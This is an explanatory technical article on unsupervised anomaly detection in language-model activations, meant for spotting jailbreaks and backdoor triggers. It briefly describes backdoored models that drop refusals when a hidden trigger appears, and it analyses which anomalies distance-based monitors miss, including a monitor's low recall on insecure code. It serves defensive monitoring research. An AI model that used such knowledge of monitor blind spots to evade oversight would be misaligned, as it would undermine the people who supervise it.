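# Unsupervised anomaly detection in neural network activations

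## Activations, anomalies and two ways of looking for them

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and physicists use it to look for signs of particles that current theory does not predict. Researchers also apply it to a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally while processing an input. An unusual activation can be a sign of an unusual input, such as a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safety training, a secret trigger phrase that an attacker planted during training, or a kind of request that the developers never tested. Unsupervised methods look for such activations without examples of the anomaly.

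### From a conversation to vectors

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and computes another from it, and an activation is any one of these vectors, for one particular input. A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token then has a running vector of its own, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Every layer reads the current vector, computes a result and adds that result back in. Since layers change the vector only by addition, after layer $\ell$ it equals

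$$x_\ell = x_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_\ell ,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $r_k$ is the result of layer $k$. Some layers compute their results partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, which is how the vector at the end of a prompt comes to carry information about the words before it.

Elhage and colleagues say the vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 small, an early model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *VASAE* (2026). Vector length does not closely follow model size. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also has vectors of 4,096 numbers, although its 102.6 billion parameters are over twelve times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a length of 2,880 for both of its models.

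A chat of 1,000 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B therefore produces 32,000 vectors, or about 131 million numbers, and anyone building a detector has to choose which to keep. The smallest choice is one token at one layer. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) keeps only the vector at the last token of a prompt, usually at layer 20 of 24, which leaves about a thousand numbers per prompt. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the first token of the model's reply and joins its vectors from all layers end to end, which in Llama-3.1-8B would give 131,072 numbers per prompt. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also joins layers, to follow a prompt's whole path through the model. *VASAE* keeps every token as a separate vector, so 20,000 text sequences of at most 128 tokens produce up to 2.6 million vectors per layer.

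An anomaly detector can treat each prompt as one case, using one vector per prompt, or each token as one case, using one vector per token. Scoring every token gives a long conversation a thousand chances to set off an alarm, but it may also reveal an oddity at a single token that has faded from the vector at the end.

Distances between activations can be more meaningful than distances between raw inputs. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a white cat that is closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to other cats. A good internal representation puts the cats together. Activations also contain information that the output doesn't show. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 open models. On prompts with a one-token answer, the part of the activation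 vector most closely tied to the next token varied along fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands, but the rest of the vector still mattered to the computation.

### What counts as an anomaly

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In their formal version, normal data follow a distribution with density $p^+(x)$, and the anomalies are the points where that density is at or below some threshold $\tau$:

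$$\mathcal{A} = \{\, x : p^+(x) \le \tau \,\}.$$

Nobody knows $p^+$ for the activations of a language model, so researchers use a reference set of activations from inputs they assume are normal. "Anomalous" therefore always means anomalous relative to that reference set. For example, a question about Python is anomalous relative to a reference set of hotel bookings but normal relative to one of programming questions.

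The formula works well when the anomaly is a single activation far from all the normal data, but other anomalies do not stand out individually. Suppose we inspect a batch of 10,000 new activations and find 70 in a small region that would normally contain about 20, give or take four or five. Chance alone would almost never produce a surplus of 50, but a score based on distance will not pick out any of the 70, because each lies where normal activations also lie. Physicists look for the same kind of rare excess inside the normal region when they search for a new particle among many ordinary collisions of similar energy.

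A batch can also be anomalous as a whole even if no single activation in it is. If all 10,000 activations in a batch shift by a tenth of a standard deviation along one direction, each remains unremarkable, but the batch average is now about ten standard errors from its expected value. Ruff and colleagues call related points that are anomalous together a group anomaly, and they note that each point may be normal by itself.

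Two quantities describe these cases, both defined in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025). The anomaly fraction is the share of the batch that is anomalous, and separability is how accurately a classifier can tell the two kinds of activation apart when given labels for both. Measuring either requires knowing which activations are anomalous, so researchers can use these quantities to compare methods on test problems, but an operator can't use them to predict how rare or separable a future anomaly will be.

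The far-off point has high separability, and its anomaly fraction can be as low as one activation in the whole batch. Grosso and colleagues recommend distance-based methods for this case. The batch that moved as a whole has an anomaly fraction of 1 and almost no separability, since even the best classifier would be right about 52% of the time on single activations. They suggest training an ordinary classifier to distinguish the batch from the reference when the fraction is large. The surplus of 50 in 10,000 has a fraction of 0.5% and also has low separability. For this difficult case they built SparKer, a method that compares the whole batch with the reference set. They argue that discoveries shift towards this case over time, because reference models improve and come to cover the easy signals. The argument is persuasive for physics, but an attacker's new prompt could have any combination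 of anomaly fraction and separability.

An experiment by Zhong and Raghunathan illustrates why the anomaly fraction matters. They studied a backdoored model, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to a mixture of activations from prompts with and without the trigger. The two kinds of activations separated on the first two components when the mixture included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. The method had no reference set, and ten prompts were too few to influence the main directions of variation.

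### What "unsupervised" still requires

Here, "unsupervised" means that the detector's builder has no labelled anomalies. Someone must still supply a reference set and vouch for it, which is why the same setup has several names. Grosso and colleagues call SparKer semi-supervised because its reference is assumed to be free of anomalies. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fit their detectors only to safe data and call this both "unsupervised" and "one-class". Ruff and colleagues reserve "semi-supervised" for cases where a few labelled examples, possibly including anomalies, accompany the unlabelled data, and they find the other usage confusing.

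The reference set can itself contain anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe such a contaminated set as a mixture, with a fraction $1-\eta$ of normal data and $\eta$ of anomalous data. The larger $\eta$ is, the more the boundary of "normal" shifts to include anomalies the detector should catch. For example, inputs with a backdoor trigger will look normal if the trigger is already common in the reference set.

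Labels can also influence a detector that isn't trained on them. Llorente-Saguer fits the detector to only 200 safe prompts, but chooses the layer that best detects the harmful prompts in the evaluation set. The effect is probably small, since AUROC (a measure of detection quality, with a maximum of 1) varied by less than 0.08 between layers, but an operator facing an unknown threat could not choose the layer this way.

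### One activation, or a whole batch

Point scoring evaluates each activation separately. A batch test, which statisticians call a two-sample test, compares a collection of activations with the reference set. Both differ from a supervised probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labeled activations.

| | Point scoring | Batch test | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One new activation and a reference set | An inspected batch and a reference set | One new activation and labelled examples of both kinds |
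| What comes out | An anomaly score | One p-value for the batch | A probability that the activation belongs to the labelled kind |
| What an analyst can conclude | This activation is unusual | The batch and the reference set probably differ in distribution | This activation resembles the known examples |

Point scoring is fast enough for a system to act on the score before the model replies. Llorente-Saguer measured 0.43 milliseconds per prompt for the scoring step on a laptop graphics card. A batch test has to wait until enough activations have arrived, and an alarm does not by itself show which of them are anomalous. In the example of the surplus, nobody can tell which 50 of the 70 are the extra ones. But a batch test can detect the rare excess and the small collective shift, which point scoring cannot.

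### Ten scored cases

The standard measures are easiest to define on a small example of ten activations. Six are normal, with anomaly scores of 12, 15, 18, 21, 26 and 34. Four are anomalous, with scores of 24, 31, 40 and 55.

If the detector flags everything above 30, it catches three of the four anomalies, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the six normal cases, the one at 34, so its false-alarm rate is about 17%. Raising the threshold to 35 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%. A recall figure therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports recall at the threshold that 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed.

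AUROC doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, and with only ten cases we can calculate it by counting pairs. Four anomalies and six normal cases make 24 pairs. The anomaly that scored 24 ranks above four normal cases, the one that scored 31 ranks above five, and the other two rank above all six. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

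The p-value and power apply to batch tests. The four anomalous activations can serve as the inspected batch, the six normal ones as the reference set, and the 21 winning pairs as the test result. If the batch contained no anomalies, any four of the ten scores would be equally likely to be in it. There are 210 ways to choose four scores from ten, and seven of them give at least 21 winning pairs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when there are no anomalies, which here is 7/210, or about 0.033. It is often misread as the probability that the batch contains no anomalies. More complicated tests don't allow this kind of counting, so Grosso and colleagues run theirs many times on anomaly-free batches to learn how the result varies by chance.

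The false-alarm rate of the batch test is the share of clean batches that set off an alarm. It is at most 5% if the analyst raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability of an alarm when anomalies are present, and estimating it requires many batches. If 620 of 1,000 batches with anomalies set off the alarm, the power is about 62%. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on the false-alarm rate, the power and how common anomalies are.

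Labels improve detection when new threats resemble the old ones. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.972 for a supervised probe and 0.937 for the best detector they fitted to safe data alone. This advantage can disappear when the new threats are different. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, a classifier for unsafe conversations, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on. Its average recall on seven kinds of misbehaviour absent from the training data was about 31%.

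### Unusual does not mean harmful

An anomaly score measures how unusual an activation is, not whether it indicates harm. Ruff and colleagues point out that an anomaly may be a measurement error or the most valuable observation in the data, such as a cancer patient who survives for a very long time.

Feng and colleagues measured this problem in language models. They machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili and tested them on the guard model combined with an anomaly score based on Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the reference set in units of its spread in each direction. The combination flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. In a sense the anomaly score worked correctly, since these conversations were unlike the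 reference set.

Harmful behavior can also look ordinary. The same combination caught only 1.8% of the conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code. *TMT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in robot control, describes a physical counterpart in which a robot under an attacker's influence may make a series of plausible movements while reaching for an object the user never asked for.

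## Why many dimensions and an unknown target make detection hard

An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and the builder of an unsupervised detector doesn't know which of them an anomaly will change. The simplest detector uses all of them to measure how far each activation lies from the mean of the reference set. This works badly when an anomaly affects only a few directions, because the ordinary variation in thousands of others adds up and hides the anomaly.

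### A large shift that barely changes the distance

Suppose the coordinates of a normal activation are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from the mean is

$$r^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2 .$$

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In 4,096 dimensions the squared distance is therefore about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The distance is about 64, with a standard deviation of about $90/(2 \times 64)$, or 0.7. Nearly all normal activations lie in a thin shell between 62 and 66 from the mean. Statisticians call this the concentration of distances.

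If an activation shifts by 5 standard deviations along one direction, anyone looking at that direction alone would notice, since chance produces a value that large less than once in a million times. But the shift adds only 25 to the expected squared distance, which is 0.28 of the squared distance's standard deviation, and raises the distance from 64 to 64.2. A detector based on this distance with a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about 2% of such activations.

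Recall rises to about 70% if we measure distance within a 20-dimensional subspace that contains the shifted direction. The squared distance there has mean 20 and standard deviation 6.3, so the same increase of 25 is about 4 standard deviations. In general, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction in $d$ dimensions increases the squared distance by $\delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$ of its standard deviations. The shift would have to be about 19 standard deviations instead of 5 to stand out as clearly in all 4,096 dimensions as it does in the 20.

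The difficulty is finding the right 20 dimensions. A random 20-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, about 0.5% of the shift's squared length.

### Concentration is only part of the problem

Concentration also affects distances between points, which matters for detectors that use an activation's nearest neighbours. Beyer and colleagues proved in 1999 that, under broad conditions, the gap between the distances to the farthest and nearest points, divided by the nearest distance, approaches zero as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, call this ratio the relative contrast and show that it falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for independent coordinates.

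They also compared different ways of measuring distance, using the family

$$L_k(x,y) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^k\Big)^{1/k},$$

where $k=2$ gives ordinary Euclidean distance and $k=1$ gives Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences along each coordinate. The absolute gap between farthest and nearest grows as $d^{1/k-1/2}$. It therefore increases without limit for Manhattan distance, stays bounded for Euclidean distance and vanishes for $k$ of 3 or more. In 1,000 trials with ten random points, Manhattan distance gave the higher relative contrast 85% of the time in 2 dimensions and 98.2% of the time in 100. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend Manhattan distance for high-dimensional data, or even values of $k$ below 1.

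However, more contrast among normal points does not necessarily make an anomaly easier to find. If the 5-standard-deviation shift falls on a single coordinate, it raises the Manhattan distance from the mean by only 0.11 of that distance's standard deviation among normal points. The Euclidean distance rises by 0.28 of its own standard deviation, because squaring gives more weight to one large deviation.

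In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) complain that people lump several problems together as the "curse of dimensionality". They separate the concentration of distances from the presence of irrelevant dimensions. In a tutorial based on the survey, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012), they argue that concentration is not the main problem. They placed an outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in every dimension of a Gaussian sample of 100,000 points, and it stood out more clearly as they added dimensions because each one provided more evidence that the point was an outlier.

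They then fixed the number of dimensions at 100 and made the outlier unusual in only some of them, drawing its other coordinates from the normal distribution. The irrelevant dimensions could mask the outlier, because each relevant dimension adds only 3 to an expected squared distance of 100, which has a standard deviation of about 14. Five relevant dimensions increase the squared distance by about one standard deviation, and twenty increase it by about four. Zimek and colleagues add that detecting different outliers may require different dimensions, so no single selection will work for all of them.

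They also note that ranking points by outlier score may remain useful even when the scores are hard to interpret. A threshold that works in one number of dimensions may flag every point or none in another, so an operator who changes the layer or the subspace needs to set a new threshold.

### Effective dimension

Real activations are less hopeless than 4,096 independent coordinates, because their coordinates are correlated. If we rotate the axes to remove the correlations, some of the new directions have much more variance than others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along direction $i$. For Gaussian data, the squared distance from the mean then has mean $\sum\lambda_i$ and variance $2\sum\lambda_i^2$, and its relative spread is the same as for independent unit coordinates in

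$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

dimensions. This number is one common definition of effective dimension. It equals $d$ when all variances are equal. If 20 directions have variance 100 and the other 4,076 have variance 0.01, it is about 21.

In this second case, a shift of 5 standard deviations along one of the 20 large directions increases the squared distance by about 4 of its standard deviations, as in the 20-dimensional subspace. A shift of 5 standard deviations along one of the small directions has almost no effect, because its length is only 0.5.

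Mahalanobis distance corrects this imbalance by dividing each direction by its own spread. But this makes all 4,096 directions count equally again, so a 5-standard-deviation shift along any one of them becomes nearly invisible. A low effective dimension helps only if the detector uses it, for example by keeping the 20 large directions and discarding the rest. Such a detector misses any anomaly that lies entirely in the discarded directions.

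Chen and colleagues cite the work on high-dimensional distances as a reason to doubt that anomaly detection can work on language models, but they reply that activations are sparse, with only about 100 of some 16,000 features active at a time in some of the models they studied. Different kinds of input activate different features, so Chen and colleagues favour a separate small subspace for each neighbourhood over a single subspace for all inputs.

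### No detector is equally sensitive to everything

Any choice of distance or subspace makes some anomalies easier to detect and others harder. The table shows the recall of four anomaly scores on two kinds of anomaly at a 1% false-alarm rate, calculated for 4,096 independent unit Gaussian coordinates. One anomaly shifts a single coordinate by 5 standard deviations. The other shifts every coordinate by 0.3, which is a larger shift overall but too small to stand out in any one coordinate.

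| Anomaly score | Shift of 5 in one coordinate | Shift of 0.3 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 2% | 94% |
| Manhattan distance from the mean | 1% | 92% |
| Largest coordinate, ignoring its sign | about 60% | 2% |
| Value of the one coordinate that shifted | over 99% | 2% |

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that for small departures no test can escape this kind of trade-off. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data follow a given distribution without specifying an alternative. In Janssen's basic setting the data are Gaussian and a departure shifts their mean, as in the examples above. Take any test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and any set of mutually perpendicular directions. Let $\pi_i$ be the test's power against a shift of length $K$ along direction $i$. Then

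$$\sum_i (\pi_i-\alpha)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every test and any number of directions. It sets a fixed limit on total power, which the designer can concentrate on a few directions or spread thinly over many.

In the proof, the power a test gains in a direction equals the covariance between its decision and the likelihood ratio for a shift in that direction. When there is no anomaly, the likelihood ratios for perpendicular directions are independent. A yes-or-no decision with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ has a variance of only $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so it cannot covary strongly with many of these independent ratios at once.

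With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a shift of length 2, the budget is about 2.5. A test designed for one direction can detect the shift 64% of the time. No test can detect a shift of this length at least 50% of the time in more than 12 perpendicular directions. A test equally sensitive to all 4,096 would detect it at most 7.5% of the time, which is only slightly above the false-alarm rate.

Larger batches don't remove the trade-off. Janssen shows that the same bound holds at every sample size for departures that shrink as one over the square root of the sample size. With four times as many activations, a test can detect departures half as large, but the same bound applies to departures of that new size. The bound also applies to tests that adapt to the data. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, concludes that no adaptive goodness-of-fit test is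 superior overall.

The bound matters much less for large departures, because $e^{K^2}$ grows quickly with $K$. For a shift of length 5, it allows high power in far more than 4,096 directions, which is why the largest-coordinate score in the table can catch most 5-standard-deviation shifts without anyone specifying which coordinate to check. Many standard tests will also detect any fixed departure given enough data. The trade-off is severe for anomalies that are barely detectable from the available data, including the rare and subtle ones that motivate batch tests.

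Janssen advises statisticians to learn which departures their tests detect best and to choose one accordingly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for one-dimensional data, is roughly most sensitive to departures around the median. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) warn in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* that it would probably miss outliers in the tails, which the related Anderson–Darling test might catch.

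Learned detectors are also better at detecting some anomalies than others. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, and physicists use the reconstruction error as an anomaly score. Amram and colleagues describe autoencoders applied to jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. One trained on ordinary jets could identify the more complex jets from top quarks as anomalous, but one trained on top-quark jets did poorly at identifying ordinary jets, because simple inputs are easy to reconstruct even when they are unfamiliar.

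Calling a method "model-agnostic" can therefore mean only that its designer did not specify a particular anomaly, not that it is equally sensitive to all of them. Amram and colleagues recommend building in assumptions about which deviations are plausible and running several methods with different strengths, but they caution that combining too many can reduce overall power. Grosso and colleagues accept the same limitation in SparKer. They argue that when anomalies are scarce, assumptions have to make up for the missing evidence, and they chose assumptions that favour small, local excesses.

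### Why low density does not define an anomaly

Defining anomalies as points where the normal density $p^+$ is low, as Ruff and colleagues do, doesn't avoid this problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even knowing $p^+$ exactly isn't enough to guarantee that anomalies are detected.

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how we measure volume. If an invertible function $f$ converts each point $x$ to new coordinates, the density becomes

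$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|},$$

where the denominator is the factor by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Amram and colleagues give a one-line example. Suppose a positive quantity $y$ has density proportional to $e^{-ky}$, which is highest at zero. If we record $z=\sqrt{y}$ instead, the density is proportional to $z e^{-kz^2}$, which is zero at zero. The same observation is the most normal in one set of units and the most anomalous in the other.

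Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. By stretching a single coordinate, they can give every point any density that varies continuously and stays above some positive minimum. Another change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so no point has a lower density than any other. Forcing the data into a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help in two or more dimensions, because a local rotation can swap a normal point with an anomalous one and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

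They also built an image in which a few white pixels stand out against nearly black ones. The white pixels are rare but almost identical in colour, while the nearly black ones are spread over a range of colours a thousand times as large, so both have a density of about 0.001. A method that flags low density misses the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey, which has a density of 0.0001 but which a viewer would hardly notice.

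Rotating or rescaling activations does not change their ranking by density, because a linear map scales volume by the same factor everywhere. But neural network layers are nonlinear, so the inputs that look improbable can differ from layer to layer.

These coordinate changes may seem contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely design inputs to mislead a density method. Their proofs rule out a guarantee that density methods will work, but these methods may still work well in a carefully chosen representation. Defining anomalies as points where normal data have zero density would give the same result in any coordinates, but Le Lan and Dinh respond that even slight Gaussian noise gives every point some density.

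### Typical points and density ratios

A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but normal activations in the 4,096-dimensional example almost never come near it. Shrinking every coordinate of a typical activation by a tenth reduces its distance from the mean from 64 to 57.6, about nine standard deviations below the typical distance. A score based on density or distance from the mean would rate this very unusual activation as more normal than almost every activation in the reference set.

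Typicality tests address this. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed accepting a point only if its log-density is close to the average log-density of normal data. For a single activation $x$ the condition is

$$\left|\,H + \log p^+(x)\,\right| \le \epsilon ,$$

where $H$, the entropy, is minus that average. For the unit Gaussian this becomes $|d - r^2|/2 \le \epsilon$, so the test flags activations that are too close to the mean as well as those too far away. It doesn't help with the 5-standard-deviation shift, which leaves the activation well inside the shell. Nor does it remove the dependence on coordinates. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, every point passes the test once a change of coordinates has made the density uniform.

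Changing coordinates does not affect the ratio $p^+(x)/q(x)$ between the density of normal data and a second density $q$, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. But choosing $q$ is difficult because it requires a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Scoring by density alone also involves a guess. It is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform $q$, which assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the data's original coordinates.

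A batch test, such as the likelihood-ratio test from particle physics, can estimate the second density from the inspected batch instead of guessing it. This requires enough anomalies in the batch to change the estimate noticeably. The cancellation is also exact only for the true ratio. An estimate built from a finite sample with Gaussian kernels, which are functions that peak at a chosen centre and fade with distance, still depends on distances between activations, so it depends on the coordinates and on how many of them are irrelevant.

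## Scoring one activation at a time

The Mahalanobis distance is a common anomaly score for single activations and requires only the mean and covariance matrix of the reference set. It assumes that normal activations form a single oval cloud, and most alternatives were designed for data without that shape.

### The Mahalanobis distance, step by step

Suppose the reference set contains $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers. We first compute their mean $\mu$ and then their covariance matrix

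$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{T}.$$

This is a $d \times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $x$ is

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{T} S^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix has the same effect as rotating the axes until the coordinates are uncorrelated, dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation, and then measuring ordinary distance.

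For example, take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The points $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$ are both at Euclidean distance 2.1 from the mean. For the first point, $D^2 = (4.5 - 4.05)/0.19 = 2.37$, so its Mahalanobis distance is about 1.5. For the second, $D^2 = (4.5 + 4.05)/0.19 = 45$, so the distance is about 6.7. The Mahalanobis distances differ because normal points have variance 1.9 along the diagonal where the coordinates are equal and only 0.1 across it.

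If the data are Gaussian, about 31% of normal points lie farther out than $(1.5, 1.5)$, but only about two in ten billion lie farther out than $(1.5, -1.5)$. The second point is unusual only in how its coordinates combine, since 13% of normal values in each coordinate are more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean.

### Estimating the covariance from too few samples

The covariance matrix of a 4,096-number activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 or fewer reference activations, the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least one direction, so it has no inverse. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *AP-OOD* with vectors of 1,024 numbers. One variant of the distance needed a second covariance matrix, estimated from example outliers, so they could evaluate that variant only when they had at least 1,024 outliers.

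The estimated covariance matrix can be inaccurate even when there are enough samples to invert it. Suppose all 4,096 directions have a true variance of 1 and we collect 8,192 reference activations. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix then exaggerates deviations along directions whose variance was underestimated. New normal activations have an average squared distance of about 8,200, compared with about 4,100 for the reference activations. A threshold set on the reference activations would therefore flag nearly every new normal activation.

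Shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix:

$$S_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\bar{v}\,I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\bar{v}$ is the average variance of the coordinates and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Every direction then has a variance of at least $\lambda\bar{v}$, so the inverse exists. We can choose $\lambda$ without any anomalies, for instance by taking the value under which a Gaussian best predicts some held-out normal activations.

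But shrinkage also weakens real correlations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correlation in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the distance of $(1.5, -1.5)$ falls from 6.7 to 4.9.

For Gaussian data with a known covariance, a chi-squared table gives the threshold. Real activations may not be Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of held-out normal activations. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes the convention for image classifiers, which is to accept 95% of normal validation images and so tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate.

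### When normal activations form several clusters

Suppose half of the reference values lie near −3 and half near 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 3. A new value of 0 is anomalous because it falls in the empty gap between the groups, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible, while typical normal values have a distance of about 1.

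Image classifiers have a remedy because their training data come with class labels. Kim and Yoon describe a version that computes one mean per class and a single covariance matrix from the deviations around those means. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class mean. They also explain an improvement by Müller and Hein, who first scale each activation to length 1, which makes the data fit the Gaussian assumption better. However, this scaling hides any anomaly that differs from normal activations only in length.

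Kim and Yoon noticed that a normal image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an unusual image's distances to the class means vary less. Adding this variation to the score improved detection on three image benchmarks. Chatbot conversations have no agreed classes, however, so anyone applying this method to them would first have to find clusters.

A Gaussian mixture finds them from the data. It models the density of normal activations as

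$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, S_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in cluster $k$, and the anomaly score is $-\log p(x)$. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating which cluster each activation belongs to and recomputing the clusters' means and covariances. The builder has to choose $K$ and accept that every cluster is oval.

With ten clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the model has 84 million covariance entries to estimate. A cluster can also collapse onto a single reference activation, where its density grows without limit. Setting all correlations to zero makes the fit more stable, but a single-cluster model then gives $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$ the same score.

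### Comparing an activation with its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods score a new activation by its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, so they don't need to describe the clusters. The value of $k$ is often small, such as 3. In the two-cluster example, the value 0 is far from every reference value, so it gets a high score. The detector has to store the reference set and search it for each new activation. Distances also become more alike in many dimensions, which makes near and far neighbours harder to tell apart.

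The method applies one threshold everywhere, so it assumes that normal activations are about equally dense in all regions. Suppose the reference set contains programming questions whose activations are about 1 unit apart, and casual conversations whose activations are about 10 units apart. An anomaly 5 units from the programming cluster is closer to its neighbours than an ordinary conversation is to its own, so any threshold low enough to flag the anomaly also flags ordinary conversations.

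The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around an activation with the density around its neighbours. The algorithm first computes a reachability distance from $x$ to each of its $k$ neighbours. This is the ordinary distance to the neighbour $o$ or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, whichever is larger. The local density $\rho(x)$ is 1 divided by the average of these distances, and the score is

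$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)} ,$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ neighbours. The anomaly beside the programming cluster now scores about 5, and an ordinary conversation scores about 1.

This relative measure can go wrong when an activation's neighbours are a poor standard of comparison. If the reference set contains many near-identical prompts generated from a template, their activations are packed so densely that a harmless variation on the template gets a very high score. The opposite error occurs if the reference set contains a tight group of more than $k$ anomalies. Their nearest neighbours are other anomalies in the group, which are equally dense, so new anomalies of the same kind score about 1.

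### Random cuts and learned boundaries

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest. Each tree starts with a random sample of the reference set, picks a random coordinate and cuts at a random value within its range. It then cuts each part again in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An outlier usually ends up alone after few cuts. If $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average number of cuts over all trees, the score is

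$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)} ,$$

where $c(n)$ is the average expected for a sample of $n$ points. For 256 points $c(n)$ is about 10.2, so a point that needs 10 cuts scores about 0.5 and one that needs 4 scores about 0.76.

Each cut uses a single coordinate, so the method works best when an anomaly is extreme in many individual coordinates. With typical settings of 100 trees and at most 8 cuts along any path, the forest applies at most 800 cuts to an activation. If only one of 4,096 coordinates is abnormal, it receives about 0.2 cuts on average, and most forests would never cut on it when scoring that activation. Anomalies that only break a correlation between two coordinates are even harder to detect, because isolating them takes cuts on both coordinates in the same tree.

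A one-class support vector machine instead learns a boundary around the normal data. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x_i, x)$ that is large when $x$ is near the reference activation $x_i$ and fades with distance at a rate set by its width. The kernel implicitly maps activations into another space, where the algorithm looks for a flat surface that separates them from the origin by the widest possible margin. The resulting decision function is

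$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho ,$$

and the detector flags $x$ if $f(x)$ is negative. The weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for most reference activations. A parameter $\nu$ sets an upper limit on the fraction of the reference set that may fall outside the boundary.

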